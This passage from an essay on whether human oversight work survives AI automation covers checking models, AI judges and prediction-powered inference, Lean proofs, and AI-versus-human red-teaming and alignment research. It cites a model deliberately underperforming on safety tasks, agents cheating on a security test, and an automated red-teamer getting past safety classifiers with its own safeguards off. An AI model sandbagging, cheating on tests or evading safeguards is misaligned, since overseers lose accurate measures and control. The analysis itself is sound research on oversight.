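| AI halves human execution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.2-fold |
| AI takes over all execution | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.5-fold |
| AI halves human execution and the residual falls | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 3.3-fold |
| AI takes over all execution and the residual falls | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 7.5-fold |

With a fixed residual of 0.5, the job can never lose more than a third of its labour per unit of output.

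Gan's main theoretical result is that jobs with a larger share of execution lose more labour. If human execution falls by 10 percent, a job that is 60 percent execution loses 7.5 percent of its labour, while one that is 40 percent execution loses 5.7 percent. This result follows from keeping AI out of the evaluation half of the formula. If AI cut human evaluation at the same rate as human execution, every job would lose the same proportion of its labour, and doing more checking would give workers no protection. In an appendix, Gan replaces the fixed residual with a formula in which execution and evaluation are complements, but AI still does not enter the evaluation side. Gan acknowledges that the residual is an assumption and that the strength of the complementarity is calibrated rather than estimated.

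Evaluation work may not be hard to automate. Gan used the US government's occupational database to rate jobs by their mix of tasks, and put insurance underwriters at 70 percent evaluation and accountants and auditors at 57 percent. Gan describes both as relatively routine evaluators and lists underwriters, financial examiners and credit analysts among the jobs that combine a lot of evaluation with tasks that AI can do well.

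The rating exercise was itself evaluation work, and a language model did most of it. The model rated 19,265 task descriptions, and four people rated a random sample of 200, or about 1 percent. Gan tested how well each person's ratings predicted the average of the other three and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.67. The model's ratings had correlations between 0.75 and 0.81 with the same averages. On this task, the model was closer to the human consensus than any of the four people were, though sorting task descriptions is very different from auditing a company.

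### Certification, liability and ownership of judgment

Gan expects some human work to remain permanently because people cannot fully delegate certification, liability and ownership of judgment. These are real obstacles to full automation, but we can infer little from them about how many hours of human work will be left.

Certification may require a licensed person to sign, but it doesn't always require much work before the signature. If software cuts a one-hour review to three minutes of reading, the reviewer can still sign, but the residual for that task is 0.05.

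Liability can give companies a reason to replace human checkers. A company can be liable for what its software does, just as a carmaker is liable for faulty brakes whether a person or a machine inspected them. If a machine check finds more faults than a human one, a company that has to pay for missed faults will want the machine check, unless a court or insurer insists on a person.

Ownership of judgment means that someone has to take responsibility for a decision. For example, a hospital's medical director could answer for a policy that software then applies to 100,000 patients. A human is still responsible, but the amount of human work depends on the number of policies rather than the number of patients.

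Gan's result holds for any residual above zero, even 0.001. In the example above, a residual that small would leave 0.0008 units of human labour once AI had taken over all execution. Gan also assumes the same residual for every occupation, while acknowledging that licensing and liability probably make it vary.

### The share of outputs that someone checks

AI can also make human checkers scarcer, at least for a while, because cheap execution produces more outputs to check. Gan's formula for the share that gets checked is

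checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G)

up to a maximum of 1. Here m is the mechanical share, V is the number of human checking hours available, G is the number of outputs, and κ is the human time each output takes. Suppose software can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of what they would need to do. The checked share is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of outputs doubles and the number of checkers stays the same, it falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

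| Mechanical share | Checked share at first | Checked share after outputs double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92.5% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 99.25% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The pressure on human checkers falls toward zero as the mechanical share approaches one, but the number of unchecked outputs triples in every row except the last. If there are 100 outputs at first, the unchecked number rises from 40 to 120 in the top row and from 5 to 15 in the third.

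The table probably understates how much automation helps, because it keeps κ constant. If software does more of the checking, people should need less time per output. Suppose that the mechanical share rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which halves the share left for people, and that κ also halves. The same staff could then check everything at the original volume, which would end the shortage.

An organisation that is short of checkers can also find more. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, did this as the number of papers it reviewed rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. According to Gan, the number of reviews grew 16-fold, and papers have received about four each since 2021. But reviewing is still unpaid, and since 2025 the conference has required every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers'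 confidence in their own judgments has fallen since 2019. About half of the papers made claims that the conference could in principle have tested by rerunning code, but it still had people read them.

### What was left to check in a computer-verified proof

The mechanical share has come closest to one in mathematics. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that the number of edges one has to follow to get from one corner of a many-dimensional, flat-sided shape to another never exceeds some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running a collaborative project in 2010 that tried to settle it.

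The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language, so nobody had to be paid to go through the argument line by line. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted the result because of the Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof.

Until recently, checking a proof by computer took a lot of human labour, because people had to translate the proof into formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that translating the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years for 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

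People still had to check that Lean had verified the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Among 290 results with Lean code that OpenAI released in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. An expert can usually spot a mismatch quickly, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The crucial definitions for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, run to about 5,600 lines. An AI system's success in proving the theorem from these definitions is, according to Xena, the best evidence that they are right, and it partly replaces a human reading of them.

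Someone also has to compile the code. For the Fermat proof, this took little judgment but required a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The written version of a proof needs a separate check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI can change an argument's meaning while translating it into Lean. Their example is OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, whose formal version does not match the written one. A mismatch does not undermine the theorem that Lean verified, but it matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof.

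Lean also doesn't determine what a result is good for. The conjecture matters because the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, moves from corner to corner along the edges of a shape. Huiberts explains that the disproof rules out a guaranteed fast version of the method in its traditional form, but has little practical relevance. Real software uses tricks that the theory ignores, and the smallest shape in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, a figure Huiberts got from an AI.

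Some mathematicians want more than a certificate. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a post by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman on Proofs and Prompts, describes trust in Lean as basically an appeal to authority until one has studied the result oneself. By that standard, human reading will always be necessary. This gives mathematicians a reason to study proofs, as they will at an online seminar that Kalai mentions, but it doesn't give OpenAI a reason to hire them as checkers.

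Most oversight work has no equivalent of Lean, and even in mathematics its coverage is incomplete. About 45 percent of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers without it because of a sign error, and warned in notes quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) that some results without a formal proof "could have issues."

### Pay when machines can do every task

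Gan assumes that some checking stays human at any level of AI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, instead assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, which is the paper's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Restrepo also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can keep growing only if the amount of that work grows too, or its value rises without limit. Examples are energy production, logistics and science. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can grow while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds, as with hospitality, the arts and, in Restrepo's view, judicial work. If every action by an AI agent needs approval, approving actions is a bottleneck, because approvals have to grow with the number of actions.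 A yearly decision about which uses of AI a town will allow is probably supplementary.

In Restrepo's model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated, while people may keep some supplementary work. If machines did everything except one essential task, more computing power would add less and less to output, until some of it was better used on that task. People who expect human checkers to become more valuable often argue that checking is a bottleneck, but in this model that is a reason to expect checking to be automated.

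Pay then follows the rule Autor describes, under which a person's work is worth only the computing cost it saves. If a machine can do an hour's worth of human checking with $40 of computing, no firm will pay a person more than $40 for that hour. If better algorithms cut the necessary computing by nine tenths, the limit falls to $4. The limit is the same whether the check prevents a loss of $100 or $10 million, because the firm can get the same check from the machine. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than its computing cost, since otherwise firms would automate it.

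Pay does not fall to zero in this model, because computing power always has other uses. Restrepo finds that total wages end up no lower than before AGI, because workers could otherwise move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument can fail if the zone has to compete with AI for land or energy, and it doesn't rule out lower pay in a particular occupation. If computing power is plentiful and new algorithms limit automation, workers' pay drops suddenly when a machine can do the last task their skill is good for. Until then, they may earn a large premium because nobody else can do that task.

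Labour's share of income approaches zero in Restrepo's model, not 100 percent as in Jones and Tonetti's scenario with permanently human tasks.

Restrepo's assumption is doubtful for tasks that the law reserves for people. Restrepo argues that enough computing power can make up for a missing "human touch", since few patients would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless AI with the skills of the world's best. That may be true of patients who are free to choose, but computing power can't replace a person's signature where the law requires one.

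### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that people will keep working even if machines are better at everything. It relies on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin describe a version in which people are to AGI as ants are to people. The AGI might still gain from trading with people, because any task it does itself takes time away from another.

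Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or check 20 in an hour, while a person can write one or check one. The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up five reports for every check, and the person gives up only one. Both sides gain if the AI writes and the person checks.

Having the AI write and people check works while computing power is scarce. But if people have ten hours to spare, they can check only ten reports, however many the AI writes. With 100 hours of computing, the best plan is for the AI to spend about 17 hours writing and 83 checking, which gives 1,675 checked reports, including the ten that people check. Restrepo makes the more general point that when one trading partner is large enough, it produces both goods and sets their relative price.

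That price may be too low to live on. If an hour of computing costs $60, each AI check costs $3, so a person who checks one report an hour can earn at most $3 an hour.

The principle also allows for people's advantage to be in writing reports rather than checking them. If the AI improves from 20 checks an hour to 200 and still writes 100 reports, each check takes it only as long as writing half a report. A check still takes the person as long as writing a whole report, so now the person should write and the AI should check. This is more plausible than it sounds, since checking is often much easier than producing, as it is for proofs in Lean.

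The example also assumes that human and machine checks differ only in speed. If people cannot detect a certain kind of error, giving them more hours will not help. If an AI agent has to wait for a person's answer, the delay can cost more than the saved computing power is worth. Comparative advantage is a decent reason to think that people will find something useful to do, but not that it will be oversight.

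### Oversight tasks with a clear score

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that AI has overtaken experts fastest on tasks that are bounded, well specified and easy to evaluate. They conclude that people should concentrate on specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing AI. But some verification tasks also have these three properties, so their description of what AI does well covers part of the work they recommend for people.

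Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides alignment work (making AI systems behave as intended) more finely, into three types. Empirical research involves running experiments towards a given aim, such as testing which training method raises a model's score on a safety test. Conceptual research involves working out what the aim should be and how to measure it. Direct work involves making a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or monitoring it during training.

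Cotton-Barratt considers empirical research the most obvious fit for current AI, because it takes much the same skills as the research that makes AI more capable, which companies are automating anyway. Direct work could also use a great deal of AI labour. It includes oversight tasks such as auditing training data and monitoring a model during training, so a job is not protected from automation just because it involves oversight. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no reliable signal of progress.

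The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls tasks with a clear score "number-go-up" tasks. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people can delegate such tasks even to an AI they don't trust, because anyone can measure the result. Examples include making models resist attempts to break their rules, and auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another tries to find it.

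| Oversight task | How clear is the score? |
|---|---|
| Make a model break a stated rule | Clear, because the model either breaks it or doesn't |
| Find a flaw that another team has hidden in a model | Clear, because that team knows the answer |
| Screen training data for a listed kind of content | Fairly clear, if there are labelled examples to compare with |
| Predict whether a safety method will work on a smarter model | Unclear until the smarter model exists |
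| Decide which behaviours a test should count as harmful | No agreed score |

The first two rows describe much of what red-teamers and outside testers do. Automation could therefore replace even the inventive red-teamers whom the bicycle model favours, because it is easy to tell whether a new attack has worked.

Even a clear score shows how well a model did, but not how well it could have done. frmsaul cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had deliberately underperformed on safety research tasks. Scores can also be too high, as with the OpenAI agents that cheated on their security test in July. A person or another system has to check for deliberate underperformance and cheating.

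### Choosing what to measure

frmsaul expects people to go on deciding which scores are worth raising, even if AI does all the work of raising them. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point about the near future. If AI soon runs a great many experiments, it becomes more important to specify the right numbers for it to aim at. In economic terms, choosing the measure is a complement to automated research, at least for now.

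Cotton-Barratt doesn't treat this as permanent, however, and suggests ways to automate conceptual research, including better training data and tests of conceptual skill. If nobody can tell a good measure from a bad one, it is hard to train an AI to choose well and also hard to show that a human expert chooses better.

The case for human involvement is stronger when the choice depends on what people want. For example, how many false alarms are worth one prevented disaster depends partly on whose interests count. An AI might predict people's answers very accurately, but people could still reasonably insist on deciding for themselves. That gives them a lasting claim to authority, but they might exercise it through a vote or a board meeting, which wouldn't necessarily create many jobs.

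Choosing measures takes far fewer hours than applying them. Suppose five people spend a month, or 800 hours in total, designing an automated test that grades a million outputs. Reading those outputs at six minutes each would take 100,000 hours. The designers may have steady work, because measures stop being useful over time. Margondai and colleagues note that high scores on popular benchmarks have already forced evaluators to build harder ones. But even if the five have to design a new test every month to grade another million outputs, they replace 625 full-time readers.

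## How many human judgments an AI judge can replace: results from statistics

An AI judge, a model that grades other models' outputs, can grade a million outputs, but its grades are useful only if they are right. The usual way to check is for people to grade some of the same outputs. Statistics can tell us how many they have to grade, and therefore how many human labels (verdicts such as "correct" or "harmful") the AI judge makes unnecessary. This number is a direct measure of how much human grading the judge can replace.

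To estimate what share of a new model's answers are correct without an AI judge, a developer can have people grade a random sample. If the true share is θ and they grade n answers, the standard error of the estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is the square root of θ(1 − θ)/n. For a model that gets 80 percent right, a standard error of two percentage points requires 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02² = 400 graded answers. That number is the same whether the model produces a hundred thousand answers or a hundred million, so when people only need to know average quality, growth in AI output doesn't add to their work, even without an AI judge.

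### Why the judge's own score is not enough

The cheapest option is to let the judge grade everything and report its score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this can rank models in the wrong order when they are better than the judge. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the judge itself would get 80 right. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and A gets five more right while B gets ten more. The judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own, so it marks A's five extra correct answers and B's ten as wrong, and it accepts all their other answers, including the incorrect ones. A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is the better model.

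Even a judge that agrees with people on 90 percent of answers can estimate a model's score ten points too high or too low. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions a judge would need more than 99 percent agreement to guarantee the right ranking.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses a few human labels to correct an estimate based on many machine verdicts. Suppose an AI judge grades 10,000 answers and passes 85 percent. People grade another 400 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge grades those too. People pass 79 percent of the 400 and the judge passes 86 percent, so the judge's pass rate is seven points too high. Subtracting seven points from 85 percent gives a corrected estimate of 78 percent.

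People alone would have estimated 79 percent. But the judge passed slightly more of the 400 answers than of the 10,000, which suggests that the 400 happened to be a little easier than average, and the method takes off a point for that. How much it should take off depends on how closely the judge tracks people's verdicts, so a later version adds a weight λ:

estimate = human average − λ × (judge's average on the human sample − judge's average on the large sample)

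With λ = 1 this gives 78 percent again, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. If the judge grades a practically unlimited number of answers and λ has its best value, the variance of the estimate is

θ(1 − θ)/n × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. The number of human labels needed for a given precision shrinks by the same factor, 1 − r². Roughly speaking, the judge accounts for a share r² of the variation in human verdicts, and people only have to pin down the rest.

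| Correlation between judge and people (r) | Share of human labels still needed | Labels needed instead of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 300 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 204 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 76 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 39 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 8 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.7 with human judgments saves about half of the human work, and one with a correlation of 0.9 saves about four fifths. The last row is too optimistic to rely on, because simulations in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) differ noticeably from the formula when there are fewer than 20 labels.

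*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the estimate remains valid even with a poor AI judge, but such a judge does not reduce the number of human labels needed. This guarantee requires that the judge did not learn from the labels used to correct it. The method also assumes that the human labels are right.

### The factor-two limit

When a developer releases its best model yet, any available judge is probably a weaker model. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge agrees with people at least half of the time, but no more often than the new model answers correctly, then r² cannot exceed 0.5. This means no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge grades.

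The theorem applies when verdicts are yes-or-no, humans label a random sample, and the method is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference.

The proof begins by showing that no unbiased method can beat the weighted version of prediction-powered inference. This follows from the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard result on how precise an estimate can be, and it means that only r matters. Dorner and colleagues then write r² as a function of the judge's agreement with people, the model's score and the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Whatever the first two numbers are, r² is highest if the judge rejects either none of the wrong answers or all of them. If it rejects none, r² is at most 1/9. If it rejects all of them, the best case is a judge exactly as accurate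 as the model. With x for their shared accuracy, r² is then 1 − 1/(2x), which approaches 0.5 as x approaches 1. (Below an accuracy of two thirds, the best case is different, but r² stays under a quarter.)

There is also a simple way to see why such a judge is of limited use. If it makes at least as many errors as the model, then at least half of its rejections are false alarms. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes ten errors in grading them:

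| The judge's ten errors | Agreement with people | r² | Human labels still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rejects ten correct answers | 90% | 0.44 | 56% |
| It rejects five correct answers and passes five wrong ones | 90% | 0.20 | 80% |
| It passes all ten wrong answers | 90% | 0 | 100% |

The judge in the last row passes everything. It agrees with people as often as the other judges do but saves no work.

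A judge stronger than the model it grades can save many more human judgments. If it makes half as many errors as the model, the upper limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four, and if it makes a tenth as many, to a factor of 20. When Dorner and colleagues tested 2024's leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when those models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

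The theorem applies when a developer uses last year's model to judge its newest one, but not when a company runs a cheap model in its product and has the best available model grade it. It also doesn't apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, as with computer-checked proofs.

The theorem also applies to human judges. If the judge is a crowd of lightly trained raters whose majority verdict is right less often than the model, their labels can replace at most half of the experts' labels. The theorem therefore limits the replacement of specialists but not of general raters. Even for specialists, the limit applies to the share of labels that a judge can replace, which doesn't determine how many hours of work are left. Half of 400 labels is 200, which one person can finish in a few days at six minutes per label.

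Newer judges have not obviously done better. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade one another, giving 56 judge-model pairs, and used the tests' answer keys in place of human labels. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, only six of the 56 pairs needed fewer labels than a plain random sample. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84 percent of the time when it graded GPT-5.5, yet using it as a judge would have required four times as many labels as using no judge. GPT-5.5 had answered 81 percent of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been nearly as accurate.

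These results somewhat understate the value of AI judges, because Choi and colleagues use a different correction, which can do worse than using no judge. The weighted version of prediction-powered inference would have given little weight to an unhelpful judge. But on this evidence, a judge's accuracy is a very poor guide to how much human work it saves.

### When judges and models make the same mistakes

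The judge that got 80 questions right did especially badly with model B. The ten answers it rejected were all correct, and it passed all ten of B's errors because it had made the same ones. With correction, this judge would save about 1 percent of the human labels. When a judge shares all of the model's mistakes and adds some of its own, the saving is at most a ninth.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models share mistakes. Simply counting agreement would be misleading. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, are both right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they look 82 percent alike. Goel and colleagues subtract this expected agreement:

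similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models were right or wrong together on 91 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. A similarity of zero means they agree no more often than their accuracy implies. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

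Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, because good models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges. But with the models' accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B 71 percent correct and Llama-3.1-70B, from another developer, 67 percent correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B got 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B got 51 percent.

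They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both tests, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If the trend has continued, a developer can't get an independent check just by using a competitor's model as the judge. But the models were much weaker than today's, and the comparison used only multiple-choice questions. Faulty answer keys may also explain some of the similarity. When the key is wrong, all the models that give the right answer appear to make the same mistake, and better models will do this more often. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists MMLU-Pro among the tests with errors in their keys.

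When one checker backs up another, whether they miss the same errors can matter more than how accurate the backup is on its own. Suppose an AI judge misses 10 percent of serious errors. If a second judge misses 5 percent, and the first judge misses all of those too, 5 percent still get through. A person who misses 30 percent, independently of the first judge, would let only 3 percent through, making the person a better backup than the more accurate second judge.

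This is the best statistical argument for keeping people in the process, and it gives some empirical support to Catalini, Hui and Wu's warning about blind spots that AI systems share. But the argument depends on people making different mistakes from the models, which Goel and colleagues did not test. They do cite image-recognition research in which models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

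### When the human labels are wrong

So far, the human verdict has been treated as correct. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found that this assumption no longer holds for some expert work. They collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, along with the specialists' own solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for an average of under $3 each.

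Astra failed only one problem, which was to reconstruct an equation from a plotted curve. No other model solved it either. Chandra and colleagues first thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in every case.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined answers that six existing tests had marked wrong. On the three tests that drew on public exercises, they attributed only four of 152 cases to the model and the rest to faulty questions, answer keys or grading software. One program rejected P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. On CritPt, a test written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32 percent on the original 70 questions and 87.5 percent on the 54 that remained after the review.

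The corrected scores may be too high. On four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any wrong answer that was marked correct because the answer key had the same error.

As models improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose 3 percent of a test's labels are wrong. Those labels cause fewer than a tenth of the apparent errors for a model that actually gets 30 percent of the questions wrong, but about three quarters for a model that gets only 1 percent wrong. In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42 to 48 percent of the five best models' errors were on images with suspect labels, although AI judges had flagged some of those labels.

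Prediction-powered inference can't correct this problem, because it adjusts the judge's results to match human labels. If reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of correct answers, a perfect model will score 95 percent, and more labels will only make that wrong figure more precise. A developer in this position needs more accurate labels, and so probably needs experts who can settle disputes between a model and an answer key more than raters who work quickly. But in both physics studies, the experts knew where to look because of the disagreement with the model, and Chandra and colleagues' specialists had missed their own errors until then.

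### Where to spend a fixed number of checks

An organisation with a fixed budget for human checks can also make them go further by choosing where to use them. If it wants to estimate quality across many tasks, a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 gives the best division. The number of labels for each task should be proportional to

√(importance × remaining variation / cost per label)

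where the remaining variation is whatever the AI's predictions leave unexplained. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, apply this to a survey of 68 questions in which a language model predicted people's answers. The remaining variation was ten times as large for the hardest question as for the easiest. With equal importance and cost, the hardest question should therefore get about three times as many human answers.

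Nobody knows these differences in advance, so Ye and colleagues' method estimates them as it spends the budget. Each new label goes to the task where it could reduce the error most for its cost, given how uncertain the estimates still are. Compared with an even split, this saved up to 22.7 percent of the human labels in simulations and up to 4.5 percent in the real survey, far less than a good AI judge can save.

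Choi and colleagues also found that a simple rule for allocating labels can do nearly as well as the ideal one. They divided GPT-5.5's answers into bands by the model's stated confidence and spread 200 labels over the bands. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when each band got the same number of labels and 2.5 when each band got labels in proportion to its size. The theoretical best was 2.4.

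Finding individual errors requires a different approach from estimating an average. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong. A random sample of 400 will contain about four of them. If an AI judge can pick out 400 suspicious outputs that include 80 of the errors, people can find all 80 with the same amount of work. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a project in which a panel of models ranked 4,917 labelled examples of word meanings by how strongly the models disputed the label, and people reviewed only the most disputed ones.

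With this approach, nobody looks at the errors that all the models miss. People can search for them by checking a random sample of the outputs that the models did not flag, but if errors are rare, the sample must be large. If people check 300 random outputs and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 percent. To show that it is below 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000 checks without an error. Better AI could therefore increase the demand for human checking, because customers who trust it with riskier work may insist on a lower error rate, and each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many checks to confirm.

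All of these calculations assume that people carry out the checks. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much effort to put into checking an AI system's output. In its main example, the employer loses twice as much as the worker when a task fails. Two rational workers who differ only slightly in their ability to spot errors can then make different choices, with one checking the output and the other passing it on unread.

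## Experiments that compare human and automated testers, auditors and researchers

One way to find out whether AI can replace a tester is to give people and an AI system the same job and compare what they find. In experiments from 2026, AI systems beat experienced people at getting past a model's safeguards and at improving a model's scores on safety tests. Fewer experiments compare them on auditing. Most of the experiments also don't test a person working with the AI, which is the arrangement that matters most for checkers' jobs.

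### Red-teaming

Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting ways to get dangerous answers past its safeguards. In February 2026, the company set a goal of developing an internal method by January 1, 2027 that could match or beat the combined findings of its hundreds of bounty participants. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has completed or changed, lists this one as met on October 6, 2026.

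The test used eight questions from bounties on biological weapons. Anthropic tried each question on three generations of its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. This gave 24 comparisons between its automated system and the best human submission. The automated system won 23 and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

In November, Anthropic published a longer account of the system, which it calls Anvil. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report on that account, people spent 430 hours on one of the bounties over more than seven weeks. They found a serious weakness on one of the eight questions and milder ones on three others. Over seven weeks, 430 hours is a fairly small effort, equal to about one and a half people working full time.

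People still found kinds of weakness that Anvil missed. Claude sorted a sample of human and Anvil attempts into 54 kinds of strategy. Both used 30 of them, while 18, a third of the total, appeared only in the human sample and six only in Anvil's. The strategies that only people used were less effective, with a median score of 0.38 against 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. Anvil also scored higher on average on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. People therefore seem to add variety more than severity, though a larger sample might show that Anvil also uses some of the 18.

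Anthropic built the system, designed the test and graded the results, so an outside group should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the exact score. The 24 comparisons come from only eight questions, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent comparisons would. An internal system may also have access that bounty participants lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found more sophisticated weaknesses when they had deeper access. Researchers can also give Anvil starting strategies, so some of its success may come from earlier human work.

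The measured gap between the experts and Anvil also depends on how success is defined. In a separate cybersecurity test, outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported success on 11. Anthropic reviewed their records and found that nine of the 11 did not meet its strict definition. Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations in the test, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first success on each. Counting all the successes the experts reported would raise their total from 2 in 22 to 11 in 22, which is still a lower rate than Anvil's.

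Anvil's advantage may be mostly speed. In a third test, on keeping a model's hidden reasoning private, it made its first substantial finding after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. But the worst leaks the two sides found were about equally severe, 凤凰网 reports. Speed matters a lot to a developer that has only a few days to test a model before release, but over a longer period people might find the same problems.

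Outside red-teamers can't simply copy the method, because the attacking model's safeguards stopped up to 97 percent of test sessions when Anthropic left them on. Developers can switch those safeguards off, so they are best placed to replace human red-teamers with AI.

Anthropic also wants to automate some of the work of incident investigators. In its current safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates misuse with "minimal or no human involvement", starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

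### Alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared how well AI agents and human researchers find training methods that make a model behave better without making it less capable. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten common failures, such as deception, and for each one a small open model that exhibited it.

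Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up. It then trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

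If training raises a model's honesty score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, it closes half of the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 80 percent of the gap on one and 20 percent on the other scores 40 percent, not 50. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero.

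The 28 human researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They could use AI to search for papers and to write up the idea, but they had to come up with it themselves. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

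The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. Across all ten failures, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
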